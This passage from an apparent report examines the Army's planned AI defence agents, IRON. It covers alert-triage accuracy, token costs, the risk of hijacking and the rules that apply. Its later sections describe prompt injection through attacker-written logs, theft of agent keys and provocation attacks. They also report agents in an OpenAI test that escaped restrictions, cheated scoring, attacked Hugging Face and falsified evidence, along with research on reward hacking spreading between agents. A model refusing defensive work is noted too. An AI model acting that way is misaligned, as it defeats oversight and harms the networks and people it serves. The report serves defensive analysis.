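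The laptop's threshold is surprisingly low. If all 1,047 flagged alerts concerned laptops, isolating every one would lose about 1,000 afternoons and save the equivalent of nearly 2,400. In practice, the harm from isolation grows faster than the number of laptops isolated, because analysts can check and release one laptop in an afternoon, but not a thousand. The administrators who set IRON's thresholds would therefore have good reason to choose a figure well above 2%.

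The formula also works only if *p* is trustworthy. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) trained small language models for triage that gave 90% confidence with every answer, because all the training examples had used that number. Any confidence threshold would have let those models act on either everything or nothing.

### Panoptic Junction's 87% and Eubank's two days

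The Army has published one accuracy figure for an AI tool of this kind. Panoptic Junction, an Army tool, finds a system's weak points by combining reports on current threats with the department's database for authorising IT systems. It then searches the event logs for signs of an attack. Booz Allen Hamilton built the prototype from off-the-shelf AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD using Army tool to fulfill directive under AI executive order*.

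The Army tested Griffin in two scenarios, one of which imitated Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that has hidden inside US critical infrastructure. That scenario was a demanding test because such intruders "live off the land", using legitimate tools already on the system, which makes their activity hard to tell from an administrator's.

In July 2025 the U.S. Army reported that the prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. It didn't say how many attacks the testers ran, what counted as a success, or how often the tool flagged harmless activity. Without the false alarm rate, it's hard to judge how useful the tool would be. In the example of 100,000 alerts, an 87% detection rate catches about 44 of the 50 attacks. If the tool also flagged 0.1% of the harmless alerts, 30% of its flags would be attacks, but if it flagged 5%, under 1% would be.

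DefenseScoop's *Army Cyber AI monitoring tool moves to 12-month pilot* quotes Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, who led ARCYBER at the time, as saying the missed detections were "either unsuccessful attacks or behaviors that could be categorized as benign". These misses could still matter, because a failed attack is evidence that somebody is trying to get in, and an intruder who uses the network's own tools is trying to look benign. Barrett also listed "false positive reduction" among the aims of the 12-month pilot that followed, so the prototype probably raised more false alarms than the Army wanted. The results of that pilot do not appear to be public.

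Eubank's claim that an agent could do six months of an officer's work in two days is even harder to interpret. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, so an agent running day and night for two days would be roughly 20 times as fast. But Ceder doesn't identify the task or say whether anyone compared the quality of the results. The officer may also have spent much of the six months on other duties or waiting for access to data. The claim makes it plausible that agents save ARCYBER a great deal of time on long projects, but it isn't evidence that they can judge an alert correctly in a minute.

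### How well agents judge alerts

For the academic paper *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack, and gave agents 1,247 of the resulting alerts. Each agent started from a single alert and searched the records for evidence through MCP, the standard that WWT and Crogl plan to use for IRON. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

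Five common agent designs each missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, even though they might have searched for the wrong thing. One design dismissed 99% of the attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30% when they found some. Having an agent review its own answer made its decisions worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

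The researchers then built a team of agents called AIDA. One agent investigates the alert and reaches a verdict. A second agent, which sees the evidence but not the first one's reasoning, challenges the verdict, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the search was sufficiently complete. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Its reported precision implies that it wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%.

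Those error rates are close to the ones in the invented example. About 95% of the alerts that AIDA escalated were real, in a test where 18% of all alerts came from the attack. With the same error rates and only 50 attacks in 100,000 alerts, about 4% of its escalations would be real. Of the 225 attack alerts in the test, 220 came from noisy scans of a website. Among the other five, AIDA missed all three from another kind of scan and one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to establish a pattern, but IRON most needs to stop intruders with administrator rights. AIDA had no maintenance schedules or records of what each machine was for, though. If IRON has them, it could rule out many false alarms that AIDA couldn't.

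The Army's logs probably have gaps, because its network includes very old equipment. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied which logs agents could see in 370 cases based on 56 reconstructed attacks. On average, 11 models gathered enough evidence for 44% of the attackers' actions that the available logs could reveal. This suggests that agents overlook a lot of evidence within their reach, though it isn't a detection rate, because IRON wouldn't have to reconstruct a whole attack before isolating a laptop. Other tests don't cover missing logs. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), including researchers from Canada's defence research agency, tested 11 models on 135 triage scenarios and 25 deeper investigations. They assumed that all the evidence was intact and accessible, but a real intruder might delete logs.

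Newer models can score very well. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a public investigation exercise that *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) adapted for agents. But the exercise dates from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without seeing the logs, probably because they had seen the answers in training. Claude Fable 5 also refused to continue in 5 of its 93 attempts, although the work was purely defensive. A vendor would need to rule out such refusals before relying on a commercial model to respond to an attack.

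Canale's study covers the whole sequence from raw events to response, in a simulated company with 200 staff and 35 sources of logs. Ordinary detection software ran first and passed suspicious cases to a language model. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms it received. It also closed every alert for 31 to 44% of the attacks that the earlier stages had found, so analysts would never have seen those attacks.

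Canale reduced these losses with a fixed rule that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident. In the first three simulated runs with this rule, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks whose outcome depended on its decision. In three later runs, it lost 4 of 23. The whole system found 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

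Canale calls the simulation's positive results best cases, because every system in it keeps complete logs. When he made the simulated company ten times larger, one version of the detection software found only about half as many attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day. The Army's network has more than a million users. Canale also tested his detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with no other logs to compare them with. It found the red team only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

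### Isolating the wrong machine

IRON must not only judge alerts correctly but also act on the right machine and leave the others alone. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four models 40 simulated intrusions each, with tools to isolate computers, block web domains and reset users' accounts. When the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against harmless targets as well. Depending on the model, 45 to 82.5% of the incidents included at least one wrong action.

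The errors seem to come partly from haste. GPT-5.2 had the highest error rate and acted in every incident, typically at the fourth of 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest and usually waited until about the eleventh step, but it took no action in 15 of the 40 incidents. The models checked trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38 to 54% of their actions. Barnes made the test harder by planting misleading text from the attacker in the evidence, and the models are about a year old, so current ones may act less hastily. Every incident contained a real intrusion, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would isolate something when there is no attack.

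Canale compared automatic action with human review. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes and stopped 17 attacks. When a person reviewed every alert, containment took 28.7 minutes and stopped 32. The automatic version needed 6 human reviews a day instead of 76, but 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless targets.

A team of agents can act on the wrong machine even after one agent has found the right one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a test in which the lead agent isolated a VPN gateway, a computer that lets remote users into a network. The analyst agent had traced the intruder to a different gateway and objected. The lead agent replied that it had no authority to change the target, and the final record still listed the wrong machine. If IRON becomes an "ecosystem of agents", its designers will have to decide which agent can halt an action when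 the agents disagree.

Researchers have also tested agents against simulated attacks on networks, most often in the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which software defends a network while its users keep working. The CAGE 4 network is fairly similar to a military one, with a headquarters, two deployed networks, a contractor's network, and links that close during missions. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), agents trained by trial and error in the simulator beat a team of language models, and finished in 45 seconds what took the language models 78 minutes. The researchers used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, for that comparison and ran each scenario only twice.

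Language models have done better elsewhere. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites one that, without retraining, matched the strongest trained agent submitted to CAGE 2. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports that its agent recovered from incidents 23% faster than other models, though it leaves more realistic timing to future work. The CAGE simulator also waits for each defender to choose from a short list of moves, but an intruder on the Army's network would keep going while IRON processed its next move.

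### How far one bad change can spread

The worst recent example of a defensive tool causing damage came from a faulty update, not an AI agent. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent new detection data to the Windows computers that run its security software. The data made the software look for a 21st input when there were only 20, and the error crashed Windows. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checks had let the fault through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

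Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many kept restarting, and staff had to fix them one at a time by hand. IRON's "undo" function could also fail after a bad patch, because a computer that can't start can't receive a command. Isolation is easier to reverse, because Defender can still release an isolated machine.

IRON could cause such an outage even if it correctly identified 10,000 computers that needed a patch, because the patch itself might be faulty. Testing patches on a few machines first reduces this risk, and CrowdStrike began releasing this kind of update in stages after the failure. An ordinary program could also limit how many machines IRON's agents may patch or isolate in an hour. A limit on isolation would slow the response to a real, fast-spreading attack, so administrators might prefer to let an officer raise it.

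### The token bill

According to DefenseScoop, Sok told vendors in August that the Army would "have a problem" with a pilot that looks great but ends with an inflated cost, and asked how they would keep token costs down. This cost can go unnoticed in a pilot because the pilot may handle only a small share of the alerts.

An agent that used 20,000 tokens per alert on 100,000 alerts a day would use 2 billion tokens a day. At $3 per million tokens, that would cost about $2.2 million a year, nearly as much as the whole $2.6 million pilot. Tsegai and colleagues' figures imply a price of about $3.20 per million for GPT-4.1, which would raise the total to $2.3 million. But both the price and the number of tokens vary widely, so the cost per alert is a better guide. The table scales costs from the two triage studies to 100,000 alerts a day. The Gemini costs use list prices from November 2026.

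| Design | Study | Cost per alert | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Canale | $0.0012 | $43,000 |
| One call to Gemini 4 | Canale | $0.012 | $450,000 |
| GPT-4.1 with up to three searches | Tsegai and colleagues | $0.016 | $580,000 |
| GPT-4.1 in AIDA's team of agents | Tsegai and colleagues | $0.109 | $4.0 million |

The Gemini calls were cheap partly because other software had already gathered the evidence. The Army might also pay more to run a model on a secret network.

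Even the most expensive design costs much less than having analysts review every alert. An analyst who took one minute per alert would need about 1,670 hours to get through a day's 100,000 alerts. False alarms are expensive because they also take up analysts' time. If analysts took ten minutes to check each of the 1,047 flagged alerts in the invented example, at $60 an hour, their time would cost $3.8 million a year. AIDA's tokens cost about the same, so a vendor that saved tokens by accepting more false alarms could easily raise the Army's total costs. Saving tokens can also mean missing more attacks. The cheaper GPT-4.1 design missed 40% of the attack alerts, while AIDA missed 3%.

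### Cheaper designs

The most effective way to save money is to keep most of the data away from the expensive model. In one of Canale's experiments, simple programs reduced 422,509 events a day to 4,732 suspicious signals and then to 85 alerts for the language model. The programs scored each signal, gave less weight to signals from rules that fire all the time, and combined the scores into a risk for each person or machine. That risk rose with each new signal but could never exceed 100%. The computing for this filtering cost a tiny fraction of a cent a day.

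But filters also discard some attacks. In Canale's recommended system, the stages before the model found only 127 of 209 attacks. If the Army put a filter in front of AIDA that closed 90% of the 100,000 daily alerts, the token bill would fall from $4.0 million to $400,000 a year. But if the filter also closed 5 of the 50 real alerts, IRON would miss five real alerts a day.

A small model could do the filtering, or even the whole investigation. On a sample of 300 alerts, AIDA worked as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, as with GPT-4.1. But size was a poor guide to quality. Two models with 70 and 120 billion parameters did much worse than Qwen3.5 9B, and another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was almost useless. The Army would have to test each candidate model on its own alerts.

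Running a small model locally saves money only at high volume. Canale put the cost of a reserved graphics processor at about $95 a day, while Gemini 4 cost a dollar a day for his 80 or so alerts. But his local model took about a third of a second per alert, so one processor, at about $35,000 a year, could in principle process 100,000 alerts in nine hours. The Army would need spare processors for sudden bursts of alerts. Local models would also suit ARCYBER, whose Task Force Lexington already avoids commercial frontier models partly because of token costs.

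Vendors could also cap what an agent may spend on each alert. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the limit for one model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The cap could vary by machine. A small model could decide on its own whether to isolate a clerk's laptop, while a stronger one could check any proposal to isolate a command-post server. Even an investigation ten times as expensive as AIDA's would cost about a dollar, which is trivial compared with the harm of disconnecting that server by mistake.

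## Could the defending agents be hijacked or go astray?

The agents could be hijacked or go astray, and either could do more harm than misjudging an alert. Sok raised the danger when he described Griffin to vendors in August, DefenseScoop reported. If the Army has "a bunch of agents roaming around" and an adversary attacks them, he said, "now we're exposed". He was worried about the Army's attack surface, meaning all the places where an intruder could try to get in or cause damage. Every new program adds to it, and security software adds more than most because it needs wide access.

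IRON would be an unusually attractive target. Its commands can cut machines off from the network, so whoever controlled it could disable part of a base without writing any malicious software. It will also need accounts on many security tools, often with more access than an intruder would start with. And it has to read text that attackers wrote. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) points out that security logs are full of such text, because attackers choose the web addresses they request, the headers of their emails and the usernames they try. A language model may follow instructions in that text instead of treating it as evidence, as a human analyst would.

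### Injection, theft and provocation

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in data that an AI model will read. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls it "agent hijacking" when the hidden instructions cause an agent to take harmful actions. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't always tell them apart. An intruder on the Army's network would probably want IRON to dismiss an alert as harmless, which wouldn't disconnect any users and so wouldn't prompt complaints.

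Insiders can misuse an agent in a similar way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of an agent that installs patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the employee's own permissions do not. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy". IRON's functions include patching, so the Army could face this problem.

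An attacker who steals the agent's access doesn't need to fool the model. Agents prove their identity to other programs with secret keys, and the guidance warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share among several agents or never change. With IRON's key for Defender, an intruder could isolate the computers of the analysts looking for him, or release a machine that IRON had isolated. IRON's confidence thresholds wouldn't stop these commands if Defender accepted them directly, and the logs would show them as IRON's.

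An attacker can provoke IRON without hidden instructions or a stolen key, by making a healthy machine look infected so that IRON isolates it as designed. Ordinary playbooks have the same weakness, and an agent that considers context might be harder to provoke than a script. But a threshold for acting based on past false positives is suited to mistakes that fall on machines more or less at random. An attacker would instead choose the server whose loss would do the most harm, at the worst moment. For important servers, IRON should therefore rely on evidence that is hard to fake, such as agreement between sensors that an intruder would have to fool separately.

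An attacker could also overload IRON. The guidance describes "sponge attacks", which make an agent waste computing power. A flood of puzzling alerts could increase the Army's token bill and delay work on the alert that mattered.

### How often prompt injection works

The largest recent test was a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer, so an analyst who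 read only that answer would not have noticed a successful attack.

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3% of the total. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier competition in 2025 had a similar result, with more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

Even low success rates like these pose a risk because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, show how much repeated attempts can help attackers. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, VentureBeat reported. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards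 and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. IRON, with its seven functions and fixed interfaces, should be closer to the restricted environment, but it will also read far more text from strangers than most coding agents do.

The competition gave attackers advantages they would lack on the Army's network. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. An intruder on the Army's network would not see IRON's instructions or reasoning, but could learn something from whether the connection dropped. Failed attempts might also expose the intruder, because ordinary logs should rarely contain orders addressed to an AI, and a filter could raise an alert when it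 found one. The filter would be less likely to catch false statements worded like ordinary data.

Newer models are better at resisting prompt injection. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark that tests this. But a good score on known attacks can be misleading, because attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues point to defences that reportedly blocked every attack until new ones easily got past them. The Army would need people, or the agentic purple teams planned under ARDS, to keep inventing new attacks on IRON.

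It would also have to test resistance to injection separately from skill at triage. In the competition, a model's general capability was only weakly related to its robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to hijack. Small models that the Army could run cheaply on its own computers need particular scrutiny. The researchers released 95 attacks, chosen because they worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models, so the number doesn't measure how much weaker Qwen is.

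### The Hugging Face break-in

Agents can also do serious damage without any attacker. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

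METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI for six days. They relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data lacked some of the agents' activity.

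The test's designers had unknowingly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI found that most already had the correct answers through cheating, and its scoring system didn't include the extra check they were trying to defeat.

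No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI says the causes of the incident included agents adopting goals from one another, cheating, persisting at impossible tasks and communicating without authorisation.

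Sok called the break-in a "reality check" because an adversary would do such damage on purpose. The break-in is also a warning about the Army's own agents, because IRON will start with the kind of powerful access that OpenAI's agents had to break into systems to get.

The comparison has limits, though, because OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack software and ran with fewer safeguards than its public products. When OpenAI later tested the same tendency, it found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had not used its software for monitoring models' written reasoning in the original tests. That software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

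IRON's agents will have a narrower job, but they could still do it in the wrong way. The allied guidance describes a hypothetical agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible and so turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent rewarded for reducing the number of open alerts could dismiss them all, or isolate every machine that raised one. Some alerts will be impossible to resolve because the logs are missing. An agent needs to be able to stop and pass these to an analyst without this counting as a failure. OpenAI now trains its agents to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

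The incident also provides some support for Griffin. Hugging Face's security team and its own agents detected and stopped the activity on their systems, according to OpenAI's first statement, although the intruders had run code on dozens of servers.

### Cheating that spreads

If IRON becomes an "ecosystem of agents", bad habits might also pass from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems, each with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

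Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A warning from an honest agent helped much more if it came early. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had not labelled the cheat as accepted, and 82% when it had. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled "accepted". In those networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

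IRON's service tickets could act as a shared record of this kind. For example, one agent might close an alert as routine maintenance without checking the schedule, and the system would mark the ticket as resolved. Other agents that search old tickets for context might then skip the check too, and an intruder whose activity looked like maintenance could get past all of them.

The study is only indirect evidence for this. All its tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent triaging alerts would seldom have to choose between breaking a rule and visibly failing. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cheating habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only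 the previous agent's notes.

The Army could still use the results with little effort. It could test candidate models in groups as well as alone, since a model that behaves well by itself may not do so in a team. It could also require an independent check before marking a ticket as resolved. Keeping rejected shortcuts out of the tickets that agents can search might help too, although Vaid has not tested this.

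### Eubank's reply

In October, Eubank said that none of ARCYBER's agents had strayed and credited the command's "tight framework" for using them, Lawrence reported. Tight limits do leave an agent less opportunity to cause trouble.

But Eubank was talking about Task Force Lexington's agents, not IRON's, and didn't explain what would count as straying or how ARCYBER looks for it. At OpenAI, one team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. A record of good behaviour also doesn't show that an agent can resist hijacking unless someone has seriously tried to hijack it.

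### Which safeguards fit which failure

No known training method makes a language model immune to prompt injection, so designers also have to limit what a hijacked agent can do. The main principle is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separating a "Reader", which reads data, from an "Actuator", which takes action. Instructions hidden in a log then can't make the Reader isolate a machine directly, but they could still lead it to send the Actuator a false verdict. A fixed program that enforces policy wouldn't catch this, because it can't check whether the evidence against a clerk's laptop, for example, is true.

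The tools that IRON's agents use through MCP also need checking. The guidance warns that models tend to pick tools with persuasive descriptions, and that a compromised tool can send instructions back to the model. It recommends plain, standardised descriptions and a list of approved tools and versions.

Theft is easier to guard against with established methods. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, so that defenders can cancel one agent's keys without stopping the rest. For powerful actions, the guidance recommends giving an agent credentials only when it needs them and having them expire when the job is finished. It also advises a central check of identity and permission for every request. The Army could check IRON's commands this way using the policy decision points in the military's zero trust framework, which the NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar* describes. The tools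 would have to reject any command that had bypassed the check, or a thief could send them orders directly.

These measures do little against provocation, because the agent and its keys are working properly. The best protection against it is to limit the damage with blocks that expire, a cap on how many machines IRON may isolate in an hour, and human approval for critical servers. The guidance recommends approval before any high-impact action, and says that designers or operators must decide which actions qualify. If the agent decided, an injected instruction could reclassify a dangerous action as safe.

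Agents that stray or are hijacked may also falsify the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. The guidance therefore recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. This is awkward for IRON, which has to create and update service tickets that serve as its own account of what it did. Defender and the firewalls can keep separate records of the commands they receive, and a program outside IRON's control could compare those records with the tickets.

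OpenAI's technical report on the break-in similarly concludes that security controls must be independent of one another. If IRON's agents, thresholds, logs and kill switch all ran under the same administrator account, an intruder who took over that account could defeat all of them at once.

The Army is known to require some of these safeguards. DefenseScoop and Intelligence Community News don't mention the others in their accounts of the solicitation, but the full solicitation or the vendors' contracts may include them.

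| Safeguard | Failure it helps with | Publicly known requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero trust | Theft, and the spread of damage from a hijacked agent | Yes |
| Action only through existing security tools, with seven functions | Injection, theft and straying | Yes |
| A ticket for every action | Finding any of the failures afterwards | Yes |
| Kill switch and undo | Limiting the damage from any of them | Yes |
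| Separate agents for reading and acting | Injection | No |
| Separate, short-lived credentials | Theft | No |
| Logs that the agents can't change | Straying and injection | No |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | All of them, if the reviewer has time | No |
| Repeated attempts to hijack the system | Injection | No |

Limiting the agents to seven functions rules out many harmful actions, such as copying files to an outside server, but an attacker could still disrupt a base with isolation and firewall blocks alone. The list may also grow. Zero trust could cover least privilege and short-lived credentials, depending on how strictly the Army applies it to the agents.

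The most cautious part of the allied guidance, which CISA released on 1 May 2026, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IRON already goes beyond that, because isolating a military server is sensitive and not low-risk. Two of the agencies behind the guidance are American, and one of them, the NSA, is in the same department as the Army.

However, the Australian agency does not rule out agents in cyber defence. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, it recommends isolating the agents and giving them more autonomy only as confidence grows. Under this approach, people might spend months trying to hijack IRON before it is allowed to isolate a server.

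## Which rules govern an agent acting on the Army's own network?

The rules that apply to IRON are mostly general ones about who may defend a network, how to handle an incident and who may let new software connect. They leave the Army largely free to decide how much an agent may do by itself. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't cover IRON.

Pugh told AFCEA's conference in August that autonomous responses raised policy and legal questions, but he didn't list them. One policy question is probably which officer may let an agent disconnect another unit's server. Breaking Defense reported that Eubank had asked a broader question in April: "Where does AI have autonomy to do things in the cyberspace defense environment?" The legal questions probably include whether an agent may ever act on a computer outside the Army's network, and who is responsible for its mistakes. Privacy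 could be another, since IRON will read records of what soldiers do on their computers, but it should be easier to resolve because the department's users already consent to monitoring when they log in.

### The weapons directive and its exclusions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Most weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use.

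IRON falls outside the directive for two reasons. The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March, and it also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. If the department removed only the first exclusion, the directive might cover an AI agent that attacks an adversary's computers, but probably not one that isolates the Army's own laptops.

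The Army therefore doesn't have to put IRON through the tests that the directive requires for weapons. These include realistic trials against adversaries who adapt, and further tests after the system changes. A weapon must also stop, or get its operator's input, if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. The Army requires some similar controls for IRON, such as the kill switch and the audit trail, but it could drop them without violating the directive.

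The need for senior approval might not have made much difference to IRON anyway. The directive waives it for some supervised systems that protect bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, such as a gun that shoots down incoming rockets. A supervised IRON would be the closest equivalent on a network, although unlike the gun, it would disconnect a machine that the Army's own soldiers may need.

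The directive may be about to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. No updated version appears to be public. CSIS wants the department to treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead. Both proposals are about weapons, so neither would obviously extend the directive to a defensive tool like IRON.

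Directive 3000.09 applies the department's 2020 AI ethical principles to weapons, but the principles also cover the department's other AI. They hold personnel responsible for the AI they develop and use, and require them to understand it well enough for their role and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles suit IRON well, but they are too general to settle whether it may isolate a server at 90% confidence. The department may also struggle to enforce them. The office of its AI chief told government auditors that it had filled only 3 of 10 positions on its responsible AI team, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

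### Inside the network and outside it

The US military's joint doctrine for cyberspace separates running a network from defending it, and divides defence by where it happens. In the examples below, an intruder has infected a clerk's laptop.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network operations | Running and securing the network, whatever the threat | Installing a missing patch on every laptop |
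| Internal defensive measures | Countering a particular threat inside the defended network | Isolating the clerk's laptop |
| Response actions | Defending the network by acting outside it, without the permission of the affected system's owner | Deleting stolen files from the intruder's server |
| Offensive operations | Using cyberspace to project power against an adversary | Disabling an enemy's air-defence computers |

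These categories depend on the purpose and place of an action, whether a person or an agent takes it. The known functions of IRON fall into the first two. Response actions need a specific military order and much closer legal review, partly because the server the intruder is using may be in a neutral country or belong to another victim, such as a hospital. An agent may be able to justify isolating a laptop at 96% confidence, but even 99% confidence would not give it the authority to break into that server.

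The boundary can be less clear than it appears in the table. Blocking an outside address at the Army's firewall is an internal measure because it controls only what enters or leaves the Army's network. The Army also has permission to control the cloud servers it rents, although AWS or another company owns the hardware. A decoy document that only raises an alert on the Army's network is also internal, but one that runs a tracking program on the intruder's computer may not be. The deception agents that the Army is considering could therefore raise this question before IRON does.

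Even within the military's network, the DODIN, IRON may work only in the Army's part. If it traced an intruder to a Navy server, it would have to alert the Navy's defenders or block the traffic on the Army's side.

In October, Pugh spoke of using agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption", a phrase from the national cyber strategy that could allow a wider mission. Just Security interprets the strategy as supporting both defence and offensive disruption. Disrupting an attacker usually means interfering with the attacker's own systems. Public accounts of the solicitation don't give IRON that job, but adding it could change IRON's legal category.

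### Handling an incident

The department's rules for handling cyber incidents come mainly from a manual that the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2012 and an instruction on incident response from 2023. Under the manual, defenders detect an event, make a preliminary analysis, contain the damage, investigate further, restore the system and review what happened. They also have to classify the incident and report it up the chain of command.

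Containment comes before the full investigation, so IRON could isolate a laptop within a minute and still follow this sequence. Defenders must also preserve evidence. Isolation helps because the laptop keeps running and its memory stays intact, but a patch that restarts the laptop could erase traces of a program that existed only in memory. IRON would need a rule to save such evidence before it patched an infected machine.

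Speed can also conflict with an investigation. Defenders sometimes let an intruder continue for a while to learn what he wants and which other machines he controls. An agent that immediately isolates the first compromised machine would cut this observation short and warn the intruder. Administrators could give IRON a list of machines that investigators are watching, but the list would be valuable to an intruder who found it.

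### Permission to connect

Before a system may run on the department's network, a senior official called the authorising official has to accept its risk. The official reviews how the system meets security requirements, such as protecting its keys and keeping logs, and which weaknesses remain. The official can grant an authorisation to operate, with or without conditions, or refuse one. A narrower permission lets a system connect only for testing. The Army could use this permission to run IRON for a few months with access to alerts but no ability to isolate anything.

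AWS's existing approval to hold secret data would make authorisation easier, but would cover only the hosting. The agents, their connections to Defender and the AI model would all need their own review. An authorisation is mainly a judgement about security, and doesn't show how often IRON mistakes a technician for an intruder.

The review also suits agents poorly because it was designed for software that changes slowly. If WWT replaced IRON's model in March, the evidence the authorising official considered in January might no longer apply. In September 2025 the department announced a new process, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. That should suit an agent better if the monitoring covers the agent's decisions as well as missing patches and open ports. ARCYBER's AI Governance Board is also responsible for compliance, according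 to the U.S. Army, but its approval would be separate from the authorising official's.

### New rules in 2026

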